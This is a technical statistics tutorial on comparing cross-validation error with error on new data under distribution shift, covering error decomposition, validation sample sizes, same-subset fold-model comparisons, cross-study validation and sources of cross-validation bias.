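An analyst sees one raw gap and not the average over many. With normal features, ‖θ̂ − θ‖² has the same distribution as the ratio of two independent chi-squared variables with 20 and 81 degrees of freedom. (A chi-squared variable is a sum of squared standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom are the number of them.) The mean of this ratio is 20/79. The mean of its square is (20 × 22)/(79 × 77) = 0.0723, so its variance is

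0.0723 − (20/79)² = 0.0082.

The final model's conditional error on P therefore has a standard deviation of 0.09 across training sets, almost as large as the shift. For nine training sets out of ten, the error is between about 1.13 and 1.42. A model one standard deviation better than average will have an error of about 1.26 on Q, almost the same as a typical model's error on P. As explained earlier, cross-validation can't detect whether a linear model has benefited from a lucky training set.

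The shift term also varies with the training set, through the product 2δ · (θ̂ − θ), which has variance 4 × 0.10/79 = 0.0051 and standard deviation 0.07. In about 8% of training sets, estimation error moves the fitted coefficients far enough towards those of Q that the model predicts better on Q than on P.

The final model's errors on Q are normal with variance R_Q(f_D), so their squares have standard deviation √2 × R_Q(f_D), or about 1.91. Averaging over 100 new cases gives new-data noise with a standard deviation of 0.19. The ten-fold experiment in *Cross-validation* used the same number of cases and features, and its cross-validation estimate had a mean squared error of around 0.05. That makes the standard deviation of cross-validation noise about 0.22, and it should be slightly greater with five folds.

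| Term | Difference | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-data noise (m = 100) | V − R_Q(f_D) | 0 | 0.19 |
| Shift | R_Q(f_D) − R_P(f_D) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Training-set luck | R_P(f_D) − Err(100) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Sample-size term | Err(100) − Err(80) | −0.086 | 0 |
| Cross-validation noise | Err(80) − CV | 0 | about 0.22 |
| Raw gap | V − CV | 0.014 | about 0.3 |

The random terms are almost uncorrelated, so their variances add. The raw gap therefore has a standard deviation about twenty times its average and will be negative in nearly half of all such studies.

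Suppose, for instance, that the final model is a good one, with a risk of 1.180 on P and 1.310 on Q. The new sample happens to be easy and gives a validation error of 1.250, while the cross-validation error happens to be high, at 1.460. The raw gap is

−0.060 + 0.130 − 0.073 − 0.086 − 0.121 = −0.210.

The published figures would suggest that the model improved in the new population, although its risk there is 0.130 higher. The analyst cannot determine the five numbers on the left because only their sum is visible.

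This example is hard because it has only five training cases per feature. If the original dataset had 1,000 cases, the sample-size term would shrink to −0.005 and the expected raw gap would be 0.095. Training-set luck would have a standard deviation below 0.01, and cross-validation noise would have one of about 0.05. The raw gap would then be close to the true shift on average, though a single study would still measure the shift only roughly.

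With enough data, an analyst can avoid the mismatch by testing one model on both populations. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a model on part of the data from P, then compares its loss on the held-out part with its loss on Q. Training-set luck and the sample-size term drop out because both losses come from the same model. This works less well in small datasets. Holding out 20 of the 100 cases would leave only 80 for training, and the average loss over the 20 would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. Testing the fold models on the new data, as the next section describes, removes the same two terms without giving up any cases.

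### How large the new dataset must be

New-data noise is the one term that a validation study can reduce by collecting more cases. If s is the standard deviation of the model's losses on individual cases from Q, the noise has standard deviation s/√m. For a 95% margin of error of d on the validation error, the study needs roughly

m = (1.96 s/d)².

In the regression example, s is 1.91. A margin of 0.10, which is as large as the shift, requires about 1,400 new cases, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 5,600. The number of features doesn't enter the formula directly. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* likewise states that a clinical model's complexity is irrelevant to the sample size of a validation study, because the study doesn't estimate how predictors relate to the outcome.

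Far fewer new cases are enough if the aim is only to keep new-data noise from dominating the raw gap. The other terms already give the gap a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the noise from testing on 600 new cases raises this by only about 5%. Using more than 600 will still improve the estimate of how the model performs on Q, but it will barely help explain why that performance differs from the cross-validation error, because the main limitation is now having only 100 original cases.

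Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, calculate how many patients are needed to estimate a model's performance on Q when the outcome is continuous, such as blood pressure. They find the number needed to estimate each of four quantities precisely and recommend the largest of the four numbers. The first quantity is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. The second and third measure calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed values. These are the average difference between the two and the slope of observed on predicted values. The fourth is the residual variance, the variance of the prediction errors.

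Any such study needs at least 235 patients, whatever the model, to estimate the residual variance with what Archer and colleagues describe as a 10% margin of error. Their formula takes a square root, so the 10% applies to the standard deviation of the errors, and the margin on squared error is about 20%. In the regression example, 235 new cases would leave the validation error uncertain by about 0.24 in either direction, more than twice the shift. That sample size is reasonable for describing a model's performance but much too small for detecting a modest change in it.

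For R², the required number is

m = 4R²(1 − R²)²/SE²,

where SE is the standard error the study aims for. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, apply the formula to a model that predicts pain intensity in patients with chronic low back pain. An earlier validation with 53 participants had estimated R² at 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.60. To narrow the interval to a width of 0.1, a new study would need 886 participants. The other three criteria require between 184 and 258, but with 258 participants the interval for R² would still run from 0.31 to 0.49.

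Noise can look like distribution shift. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies, with 100 patients each, of a model for deterioration in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19. They generated the outcomes from the model's predictions, so the model was perfectly calibrated in the new population. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated rate of deterioration still ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. An analyst who saw one of the low rates could easily have attributed it to a difference between hospitals.

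For yes-or-no outcomes, a common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the outcome and 100 who don't. Riley and colleagues object that the right number also depends on the model and the setting, especially the spread of predicted risks. For the covid-19 model, they calculate a sample of 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. The calibration slope determines this number; 347 patients would be enough for the AUC alone. Narrowing the target interval for the slope from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the total to 2,137, which they consider hard to justify.

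Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, tested the rule of thumb by simulation. When half the patients had the outcome and predicted risks were widely spread, 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without gave a 95% interval for the AUC that averaged 0.14 wide. Doubling both groups reduced the width to 0.09, and reducing it to 0.05 took at least 700 patients in each. Siontis and colleagues found a median fall in AUC of 0.05 in published validations. A study that just satisfies the rule of thumb has a margin of error of 0.07, so it could not reliably detect a fall of 0.05 even if the original AUC were known exactly.

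*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a quicker check, which puts the standard error of an AUC at no more than about 1/(2√N), where N is the size of the smaller outcome group. This limit is 0.041 for N = 150 and 0.079 for N = 40. It is conservative, since for N = 100 it gives 0.05, while the intervals that Snell and colleagues report imply about 0.036.

Many validation studies use an existing dataset, so the sample size is fixed. Riley and colleagues suggest running the sample-size calculation in reverse before the analysis to find out how wide the intervals will be. For a study of the raw gap, the analyst should also allow for the noise in the cross-validation error, which these calculations leave out. If the two errors are independent and have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times as large, and halving one of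 the two standard errors reduces it by only about a fifth.

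## Testing the cross-validation models on the new data

The raw gap compares the final model's error on the new data with the fold models' error on the original data. An analyst can remove this mismatch between models by also testing the fold models on the new data. The same-subset comparison is the fold models' average error on the new data minus their cross-validation error. It needs no further training because cross-validation has already produced the fold models.

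Smith, Zheng and Gelman propose this design in *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*. It is for researchers who publish predictions based on a pilot study, run the full experiment, and then want to know how much the two studies differ. They use the cross-validation models on both datasets to separate that difference from errors in fitting the model, and apply the method to experiments on human behaviour. In an earlier draft, *Scoring Model Predictions using Cross-Validation* (2018), they argue for asking how much two experiments differ rather than whether they come from the same process, because almost no two do.

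### The procedure

The analyst needs the original data, new data with known outcomes, and a fitting method to run on parts of the original data. The steps are:

1. Divide the n original cases at random into K folds of equal size, and record which case is in which fold.
2. For each fold k, run the whole fitting method on the other K − 1 folds. Save the fold model f_k together with any preprocessing it depends on.
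3. Predict the cases in fold k with f_k and record the loss on each. Call the average C_k.
4. Predict all m new cases with the same f_k and record the loss on each. Call the average V_k.
5. Average the differences over the folds:

(1/K) · [ (V_1 − C_1) + (V_2 − C_2) + … + (V_K − C_K) ].

The average of the C_k is the ordinary cross-validation error.

In step 4, the analyst must average the losses, not the predictions. Suppose a new patient has a blood pressure of 150, and two fold models predict 140 and 160. Each prediction has a squared loss of 100, so the average loss is 100. But the average prediction is 150, which has a loss of zero. Averaging predictions creates an ensemble, which is often better than its members. The cross-validation error doesn't include this benefit, because only one fold model predicts each held-out case.

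Smith and colleagues score each new case with only one of the fold models. If every model scores an equal share of the new cases, the result has the same expected value as when all K models score every case. Using all K models for every case requires extra predictions but makes the result slightly less noisy.

Both halves of the comparison must use identical models, so the analyst has to keep four things fixed:

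- **Folds.** If the analyst divides the data again before testing on the new cases, the fold models will be different ones.
- **Preprocessing.** Each fold model must treat new cases exactly as it treats held-out cases, with the averages, scaling factors and selected features that it learned from its own training folds. If a new hospital's cholesterol readings are all 10% higher, rescaling them to the hospital's own average would erase a real difference before the test began.
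- **Tuning rule.** The method chooses its settings afresh within each training subset, by the same rule every time. Each fold model then keeps its settings when it meets the new data.
- **Random seeds.** Some methods, such as random forests, involve chance, and a second fit to the same cases can give a different model.

Saving the fitted models takes care of all four. Analysts who discarded them can refit them from the recorded folds and seeds, and should then check that the refitted models exactly reproduce the original cross-validation error.

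The AUC compares pairs of patients, so it is not an average of losses on single cases. The analyst can compute it for each fold model on both its held-out fold and the new data, then average the K differences. Pooling the fold models' predictions before computing the AUC would compare scores that may be on different scales.

### Why the difference is unbiased

The fold model f_k learned nothing from fold k or from the new data. To f_k, the cases in fold k are a fresh sample from P, and the new cases are a fresh sample from Q. For a given f_k, the average losses therefore have expected values

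E[ C_k | f_k ] = R_P(f_k) and E[ V_k | f_k ] = R_Q(f_k).

*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) defines a target of this kind for a single split: the risk of the model trained on one particular part of the data. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

E[ V_k − C_k | f_k ] = R_Q(f_k) − R_P(f_k).

So V_k − C_k misses its target by an amount that averages zero. The same holds for the average over all K folds. The folds depend on each other, but this does not affect the proof, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent. The same-subset comparison is therefore an unbiased estimate of

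Δ = (1/K) · [ R_Q(f_1) − R_P(f_1) + … + R_Q(f_K) − R_P(f_K) ].

The proof works for any fitting method and any loss with a finite average, but it requires independent cases and no leakage from the held-out fold or the new data into training. If P and Q are the same, Δ is zero for every training set.

The same-subset comparison contains three terms, down from five in the raw gap: the noise from having m new cases, the shift Δ, and the noise in the cross-validation error. The sample-size term is gone because every model has the same number of training cases on both sides of the comparison.

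Training-set luck no longer appears as a separate term either. In the regression example, a fold model with unusually accurate coefficients has a lower risk on P and a similarly lower risk on Q, so most of its luck cancels in Δ. But the analyst has to estimate R_P(f_k) from only the n/K cases in one fold, and the resulting cross-validation error is a poor measure of a linear model's luck. Some of the luck therefore remains in the cross-validation noise, where it averages zero.

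When Δ is also averaged over training sets, it is the difference between the method's expected test errors on Q and on P, with the method trained on n(K − 1)/K cases from P for both. Smith and colleagues say their score estimates this quantity. They compare the fitting method to a lens, because the differences it reveals between populations depend on the model. At the specialist centre described earlier, for instance, with ample training data the difference would be 200 for the rule that predicts one number for everybody and zero for the rule that predicts one number per diagnosis. A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that the populations are the same.

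### The regression example again

In the least-squares example with five folds, a fold model's expected error is 1.339 on P. The changed coefficients in Q add 0.10, which makes it 1.439 there. The expected difference is

1.439 − 1.339 = 0.100.

Unlike the raw gap, this figure does not depend on the number of folds:

| Folds | Training cases per fold model | Expected error on P | Expected error on Q | Same-subset difference | Raw gap |
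|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 | 1.790 | 0.100 | −0.337 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 | 1.439 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.290 | 1.390 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 99 | 1.256 | 1.356 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

Averaging the predictions of the five cross-validation models would hide most of the shift. The ensemble's expected error on Q is about 1.36, so its difference from the cross-validation error would average only 0.02.

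The figure of 0.100 is an average over training sets. For a single fold model with coefficients θ̂_k, the change in risk is

R_Q(f_k) − R_P(f_k) = 0.10 − 2δ · (θ̂_k − θ).

The last product has variance 4 × 0.10/59 = 0.0068, so the change varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Averaging over the five fold models reduces this only to about 0.07, because any two of them share 60 of their 80 training cases. Even with unlimited new and held-out cases, a research team would get a value between about −0.02 and 0.22 in nine datasets out of ten. Another team with its own 100 cases from P would get a different Δ, and both teams could be right about their own models.

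The result carries over well to the final model here. The errors in its coefficients almost equal the average errors of the fold models, so Δ and the final model's own change in risk typically differ by less than 0.01. How close they are depends on the fitting method and the type of shift, and an unstable method could produce a final model quite unlike its fold models. In a related warning, Bates and colleagues say in *Cross-validation* that after a simple split into training and test data, analysts should not refit the model on all the data and keep the old confidence interval, because that interval was valid only for the model they tested.

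### How precise is the result?

Five fold models tested on 100 new cases produce 500 losses, but these losses are not independent. If a new patient has unusually high blood pressure, all five models will probably underestimate it. The analyst should average the K losses for each new case and then compute the standard deviation of these m averages, s_Q. The standard error due to noise in the new data is s_Q/√m, which is about 0.19 in the regression example. Treating all 500 losses as independent would give 0.09.

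For the original data, the standard error is s_P/√n, where s_P is the standard deviation of the held-out losses. This formula relies on Bayle and colleagues' large-sample theorem for the k-fold test error. Because that error is the part of Δ that concerns P, the theorem fits this comparison better than it fits a statement about the final model.

The two errors are uncorrelated, because the noise from the new cases averages zero whatever the original data happen to be. Their variances therefore add, and an approximate standard error for the whole comparison is

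√( s_P²/n + s_Q²/m ).

In the example, with 100 cases on each side, the standard error is about 0.27. This estimate is probably a little low, since 100 cases are few for 20 coefficients and the large-sample theory may not hold. A 95% interval would extend more than 0.5 in either direction around an expected difference of 0.10. The same-subset comparison corrects the systematic error, but in this example it is about as noisy as the raw gap, and reducing that noise requires more cases. With 5,000 on each side, the standard error would be about 0.03 and a shift of 0.10 would be clear.

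The K differences V_k − C_k all share the same new cases, so dividing their standard deviation by √K also gives the wrong standard error. If the new sample happens to be easy, all K differences are too low, and the spread between them hardly reflects this.

The result depends partly on how the cases are divided into folds. The analyst can reduce this dependence by repeating the procedure with many random partitions and averaging the results. Each repetition gives one held-out loss per original case and K losses per new case, and the analyst should average each case's losses across repetitions and models before estimating the standard error. The spread between repetitions measures only the effect of the partition. Dividing it by the square root of the number of repetitions would give a standard error that shrinks towards zero as repetitions are added, even though the study has no more patients.

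### When a shift magnifies estimation error

The same-subset comparison removes differences in training size, but Δ still includes the effect of estimation error. The same errors in the fitted coefficients can add more or less to the prediction error when the population changes.

Suppose P and Q have the same coefficients and noise, but every feature has variance 1 in P and 2 in Q. This is pure covariate shift, and the model class contains the best rule for both populations, so with unlimited training data the model would be equally accurate in both. With finite data, each fitted coefficient is slightly wrong, and its error is multiplied by the feature's value in each prediction. The same coefficient errors therefore produce larger prediction errors on average in Q, where the feature values vary more.

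Xu and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift*, give a formula for this case. For least squares with a correct linear model and features centred at zero, the expected error on Q, for fixed training features, is

σ² + (σ²/n) · tr(Σ̂⁻¹ Σ).

Here n is the number of training cases, σ² is the variance of the noise, Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the training features, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in Q, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the irreducible noise, and the second is the estimation error, which grows in proportion to the variance of the features in Q.

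In the example, the estimation error of a fold model averages 20/59 = 0.339 on P. Doubling the variance of the features doubles it to 0.678, so the expected same-subset difference is

1.678 − 1.339 = 0.339.

This is more than three times the difference that the changed coefficients produced. All of it is estimation error, and it vanishes as the training set grows. If the variance in Q were half that in P, the difference would be −0.169, and the models would do better on the new population.

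The increase of 0.339 is real for these fold models, and it would not exist if P and Q were the same. But more of the original data would solve the problem, and an analyst who took the increase as proof that those data had become uninformative about Q might stop collecting them. The increase also overstates the difficulty for the final model, which has 100 training cases and an expected increase of 20/79 = 0.253.

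Xu and Tibshirani simulated the effect on a regularized method, penalised linear regression. They fitted the model to 100 training cases with 50 features and tested it on 1,000 new cases, varying only the spread of the features. Cross-validation predicted the test error well when the spread was the same in both datasets, but much less accurately as the spreads diverged.

### Repeating the comparison at several training sizes

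An analyst can detect magnified estimation error by training the fold models on different numbers of cases. The procedure extends the earlier one:

1. Keep the same K folds, and choose several training sizes up to n(K − 1)/K.
2. For each fold and each size, draw a random subset of that size from the other folds. Build each larger subset by adding cases to the smaller one.
3. Run the whole fitting method on each subset, including the tuning.
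4. Test each model on its held-out fold and on all the new cases, and compute the same-subset difference at each size.
5. Repeat with other random subsets, especially at the small sizes, and average.

The following table gives the expected differences for the regression example with 1,000 original cases and five folds, which allow training sizes up to 800.

| Training cases | Doubled feature variance | Changed coefficients | Both changes |
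|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| 200 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.312 |
| 400 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.253 |
| 800 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0.226 |

When only the feature variance changes, the difference roughly halves each time the training set doubles. When only the coefficients change, it stays at 0.100. When both change, it falls towards 0.200. This limit is twice as large because larger feature values also increase the error from using the wrong coefficients.

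If the part of the difference that depends on sample size shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the analyst can estimate the limit by doubling the difference at one training size and subtracting the difference at half that size. With 400 and 800 training cases, this gives −0.001, 0.100 and 0.199 for the three columns, all very close to the true limits. With 100 and 200 cases, the first figure would be −0.030, because the error does not yet follow the 1/n rule closely when there are only five training cases per feature.

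The analyst tests the models on the same cases at every training-set size, so part of the noise cancels in comparisons between sizes. The trend in performance can therefore be clearer than the performance at any one size. Extrapolating the trend to larger training sets is riskier for methods whose behaviour changes as data accumulate. For example, a decision tree may find a useful split only after the training set passes a certain size, and a smooth curve through the earlier results would not have predicted the improvement.

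The check establishes whether more cases from P would be likely to close the gap for the method being tested. A gap that persists at large training sizes does not prove that the relationship between features and outcome has changed. The one-number blood-pressure rule has such a gap at the specialist centre, although only the mix of patients changed.

### Cross-study validation in genomics

Researchers who predict disease from gene activity often have several small studies of the same condition from different laboratories. For years they have compared cross-validation results with results on other studies, though usually without matching the models behind the two sets of results. Bernau, Riester and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-study validation for the assessment of prediction algorithms*, train a model on each study in turn and test it on every other study. They arrange the results in a table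 with one row for each training study and one column for each test study. The diagonal, where the training and test studies are the same, contains cross-validation results.

They applied this to eight breast cancer studies, predicting how long patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours would live without the cancer spreading to distant organs. They measured performance with the C-index, which resembles the AUC and is the probability that a model correctly ranks two patients by how soon the event will occur. Guessing scores 0.5. Cross-validation gave higher scores than cross-study validation for every algorithm they tried.

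In his doctoral thesis, *Wrapper Algorithms and their Performance Assessment on High-dimensional Molecular Data*, Bernau (2014) found that the C-index was about 0.06 higher in cross-validation, across six algorithms and with two outlying studies left out. To illustrate the scale, he considers a population divided equally into high-risk and low-risk patients and a model that always identifies the group correctly. The C-index would be 0.62 if high-risk patients had 2.7 times the hazard (the rate at which the event occurs) and 0.68 if they had 5.4 times the hazard.

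The difference is a raw gap, because the diagonal of the table uses four-fold cross-validation and the other entries use models trained on a whole study. The cross-study models had a third more training data than the fold models, which should have made the drop look smaller than it was. Bernau checked this in a simulation by training a model on one dataset and testing it on a second dataset from the same simulated study. The models did slightly better in this test than in cross-validation, as expected from their larger training sets. The fold models' smaller training sets therefore cannot explain why performance was better in cross-validation than in cross-study validation. Testing the four fold models from each study on the other seven studies would have removed the mismatch in training-set size without fitting any new models.

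In 1,000 simulated collections of eight studies, with 150 patients per study, the C-index averaged about 0.65 in cross-validation and 0.55 across studies. Chance gives 0.5, so the models lost two thirds of their advantage over chance in ranking patients. More training data could not have restored all of it. Bernau tested the true coefficients of one simulated study, which an algorithm could learn only from unlimited data, on the other studies. In several of those studies, the coefficients ranked patients no better than chance.

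The simulation may exaggerate how much real studies differ. Its "true" coefficients for each study came from a model fitted to a real dataset, and some of these datasets were small, with as few as 57 patients. Estimation error in those models therefore became genuine differences between the simulated populations. This might partly explain why the gap was larger in the simulations (0.10) than in the real data (0.06).

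A high cross-validation score was also a poor guide to how well a study's models would perform on other studies. For ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, the correlation between the two was only about 0.2 when the two outlying studies were excluded. One of those outliers even gave good cross-validation results for two algorithms, although prediction to and from that study generally failed. Such a study is easy to spot in the full table because the scores in both its row and its column are poor. In *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods*, Trippa, Parmigiani and colleagues (2015) develop a statistical model that aims to find a subset of studies similar enough for a reliable comparison of algorithms.

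Ma, Sung and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the Effect of Inter-Study Variability on Estimating Prediction Error*, pooled 26 studies before training, for a total of 1,470 lung samples covering five diseases and healthy tissue. They compared ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which mixes samples from all studies, with a version that leaves out one whole study at a time. They measured sensitivity, the share of samples with a given condition that the classifier identifies correctly.

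With a support vector machine, a standard classification method, leaving out whole studies lowered the sensitivity by 0.76 for asthma, which had three studies, and by 0.01 for adenocarcinoma, a lung cancer with 14 studies. A second, very different classifier gave drops of 0.69 and 0.03. Across the six conditions, the drop tended to be smaller for conditions with more studies (rank correlation −0.93).

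The models being compared also differ in training size. Leaving out one of three asthma studies removes a third of the asthma samples on average, while ten-fold cross-validation removes a tenth. Ma and colleagues adjusted the training procedure to limit bias from unequal sample numbers, and found no significant correlation between performance and study size. Losing a few dozen of only 70 asthma samples could still matter, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.76 by itself.

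They then repeated the comparison with increasing numbers of studies for the three conditions that had at least seven. With two studies, sensitivity on a left-out study was far below the cross-validation figure, but it rose towards that figure as they added more. Chang and Geman (2015), in *Tracking Cross-Validated Estimates of Prediction Error as Studies Accumulate*, examine the same problem, treating each study as a possibly different mixture of disease subtypes.

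This resembles the check at several training sizes, but adding a study changes the training population as well as the number of samples. If the gap closes as studies are added, the cause may be greater diversity, less estimation error or both. An analyst could separate these effects by fixing the total number of training samples and drawing them from two studies, then four, then eight.

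## When cross-validation error is the wrong baseline

The raw gap and the same-subset comparison both subtract the cross-validation error, assuming that each held-out fold behaves like a fresh sample from P. If information about the held-out cases reaches the fold models, the cross-validation error is usually too low. This makes both differences too large, and an analyst will mistake the excess for distribution shift even if P and Q are identical. Matching the models does not help, because the leak affects only the error on the original data.

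*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) gives a general rule for cross-validation. In each round, the test cases should resemble the cases the model will be applied to, and the training cases should resemble the full dataset used to fit the final model.

Sometimes the folds break this rule because the sample does not represent P. Surveys, for instance, are often more likely to include large companies than small ones. Hornung and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 to 100,000 cases and sampled 1% of each, favouring cases with large outcomes. The uncorrected cross-validation error was too high for random forests, and for linear models that lacked a relevant feature. They removed the bias by dividing each held-out loss by that case's probability of selection, summing the results and dividing by the population size. The other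 failures below come from how analysts process and split the data and tune the model.

### Preprocessing before the split

Suppose a dataset has 60 patients, 10,000 features that are pure noise, and a yes-or-no outcome assigned at random. By chance, the strongest correlation between a feature and the outcome will be about 0.5. If the analyst selects the strongest features using all 60 patients before dividing them into folds, the selection will favor features that happen to fit the held-out patients. In a constructed example of this kind, Baygin and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.3%, whereas selecting features separately from each fold's training cases gives 51.7%. Accuracy on new data would be about 50%, a drop of about 43 percentage points even though the population had not changed.

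One check is to shuffle the outcomes and rerun the whole analysis, including the feature selection. Accuracy should then fall to chance.

*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing can bias the cross-validation error in either direction, even when it ignores the outcomes. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, advises that analysts may do this kind of preprocessing before cross-validation, for example by keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance.

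One of their examples predicts an outcome from a single categorical feature, such as occupation. There are C equally common categories, whose average outcomes vary around zero with variance 1. The analyst lumps together all categories that occur only once in the full dataset and predicts zero for them. For any other category, the prediction is its average in the training data. With n training cases, one held-out case and no noise, the bias of the cross-validation error is

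−(n/C) · (1 − 1/C)^n.

With 20 categories and 20 training cases, the cross-validation error averages 0.36 and the true error 0.72. The held-out case counts towards the total for its own category, so that category needs only one other training case to avoid being lumped, whereas a new case's category needs two. With 100 training cases, few categories are rare and the bias shrinks to −0.03.

In Moscovich and Rosset's main example, the cross-validation error is too high. They simulated 100 or 1,000 features, four of which had a larger spread and more influence on the outcome. They kept the eight features with the highest variance in the full dataset and fitted a linear regression. Averaged over a million runs, the held-out error exceeded the true error at every training size they tried, from 15 to 150 cases. A feature may have a high variance partly because the held-out cases have extreme values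 on it. Those values magnify any error in the feature's coefficient, which makes the held-out cases harder to predict than new ones. In one setting with 20 to 25 training cases, an analyst relying on cross-validation would have rejected the fitted model in favour of predicting zero for everybody, although the fitted model did better on new cases. Because this kind of bias raises the baseline, it can hide a real shift when the model is tested on new data.

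For a simplified version that selects one feature, the bias provably vanishes as the sample size n grows and the number of features p stays fixed. If n stays fixed and p grows, the bias approaches p/n, so it increases without limit.

Preprocessing the full dataset before cross-validation is common. Moscovich and Rosset found 20 papers with cross-validated predictions in 18 months of the journal *Science*, and seven of them had done this. Those seven results may still be correct, and the size of the bias in real applications is still unclear. An earlier study they cite, on gene-activity data, found over-optimistic results after one common preprocessing step but no substantial bias after another.

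The fix is to fit each fold model's preprocessing only on that model's training folds, as the same-subset comparison already requires. Steps that estimate nothing from the data, such as converting units, can come before the split.

### Tuning on the folds that are reported

An analyst often cross-validates a method under many settings, keeps the setting with the lowest error, and reports that error. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose 20 settings all have a true error rate of 20% and the dataset has 1,000 cases. Each cross-validation error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the 20 estimates were independent, the lowest would be 2.4 points below the true rate on average. In practice they are correlated because they use the same cases. With a correlation of 0.9, the lowest is about 0.7 points too low on average, or 2.4 points if the dataset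 has only 100 cases.

To avoid this, the analyst tunes the model separately within each outer training set. An inner cross-validation on that set chooses the setting, and the analyst refits the model with it before testing on the outer fold. This design is called nested cross-validation, but it differs from the confidence-interval method that Bates and colleagues gave the same name. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the design requires 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits. Baygin and colleagues warn that this design offers no protection if the analyst has already selected features on the full dataset.

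The same selection effect can build up when many researchers reuse one public test set, which a later section discusses.

### Shuffling data ordered in time

Random folds place each held-out case among training cases from both before and after it, whereas a model in use has only the past. Suppose an outcome has noise variance 1 and its average rises by 0.2 every season. A method that predicts the overall average trains on eight seasons, with so many cases that estimation error is negligible. Its expected squared error depends on the validation design:

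| Test | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Random folds from all eight seasons | 1.21 |
| Each season predicted from all earlier ones | 1.29 |
| Season 8 predicted from seasons 1–7 | 1.64 |
| Season 9 predicted from seasons 1–8 | 1.81 |

The average rose by 0.2 in season 9, as it had every season before, so the increase in error from 1.21 to 1.81 is not evidence that anything unusual happened that season. Season 9 does differ from the mixture of earlier seasons, but the original data were enough to predict most of the increase. Predicting each season from earlier ones respects the order of time but still gives a low error, because the early tests involve only a short stretch of drift.

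Hornung and colleagues found a similar ranking in simulations with steady drift over ten seasons. They trained linear models and random forests on 100 to 3,000 cases from the first eight seasons and estimated the true later errors from 200,000 further cases. Cross-validation with random folds underestimated the error in most settings, as did season-by-season validation. Testing on the eighth season alone gave mostly unbiased estimates for the period immediately after training, though they were noisy in small datasets. Errors rose quickly after that period, and leaving a one-season gap between the training and test data often gave a realistic estimate of these later errors.

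When only the features drifted, however, random folds worked well for linear models, because the true relationship was linear and held outside the range of the training data. They still underestimated the error of random forests. With little or no drift, season-by-season validation overestimated error because its first models had few training cases. No validation design can account for a change that begins after the data end.

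Shuffling can also make cross-validation error misleading when the data have no trend. If an analyst cuts a brain recording into overlapping windows and shuffles them, nearly identical stretches of signal end up in both the training and the held-out folds. Keeping each recording in a single fold prevents this.

Neighbouring places can resemble each other, so for predictions in new regions, Hornung and colleagues recommend holding out whole areas, with an empty buffer zone around them if the new regions lie far from the data. Random folds may be good enough for filling gaps within an evenly sampled region.

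### Several records from one person or site

Ten sites contribute 100 cases each. Each case's outcome is the sum of an overall average, a site effect with variance 0.25, and noise with variance 1. The model predicts the average of a site's training cases if the site is in the training data, and the average of all ten site means otherwise.

| Test | Expected squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation | 1 + 1/90 | 1.01 |
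| Final model at a new site | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25/10 + 1/1,000 | 1.28 |
| Leaving out one site at a time | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25/9 + 1/900 | 1.28 |

With random folds, each held-out case has about 90 training cases from its own site, and averaging them gives the site effect almost exactly. A new site has no training cases, so its effect can't be estimated this way. The expected raw gap is therefore 0.265, even though the new site comes from the same population of sites as the other ten, and the same-subset comparison gives the same value. If the folds are whole sites, the raw gap is −0.003 and the same-subset difference is zero.

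If the model ignores the site and predicts one overall average, most of the gap disappears. Random folds then give an error of 1.23, and a new site still gives 1.28. The remaining gap of 0.05 exists because the held-out case's own site contributes a tenth of the training data. With 50 sites, the gap would be 0.01.

Simulations by Hornung and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared random folds with folds made of whole clusters. When the features varied freely within clusters, random folds gave only slightly lower errors with 10 clusters, and there was no notable difference with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, as family income is within a household, random folds gave much lower errors in many settings. Such a feature can help a model identify the cluster, much as the site label does here. Earlier studies had found larger biases, perhaps because their outcomes were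 also constant within clusters or because they had a few large clusters.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared cross-validation using random folds with cross-validation that leaves out one source at a time. They used 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise 17 diagnoses and rhythms. They treated each source in turn as the new one and cross-validated both ways on the other four. The table shows how much each method overstated the AUC at the new source on average, and the typical size of its error (the root mean square).

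| Classifier | Random folds: overstatement | Whole sources: overstatement | Random folds: typical error | Whole sources: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual neural network | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
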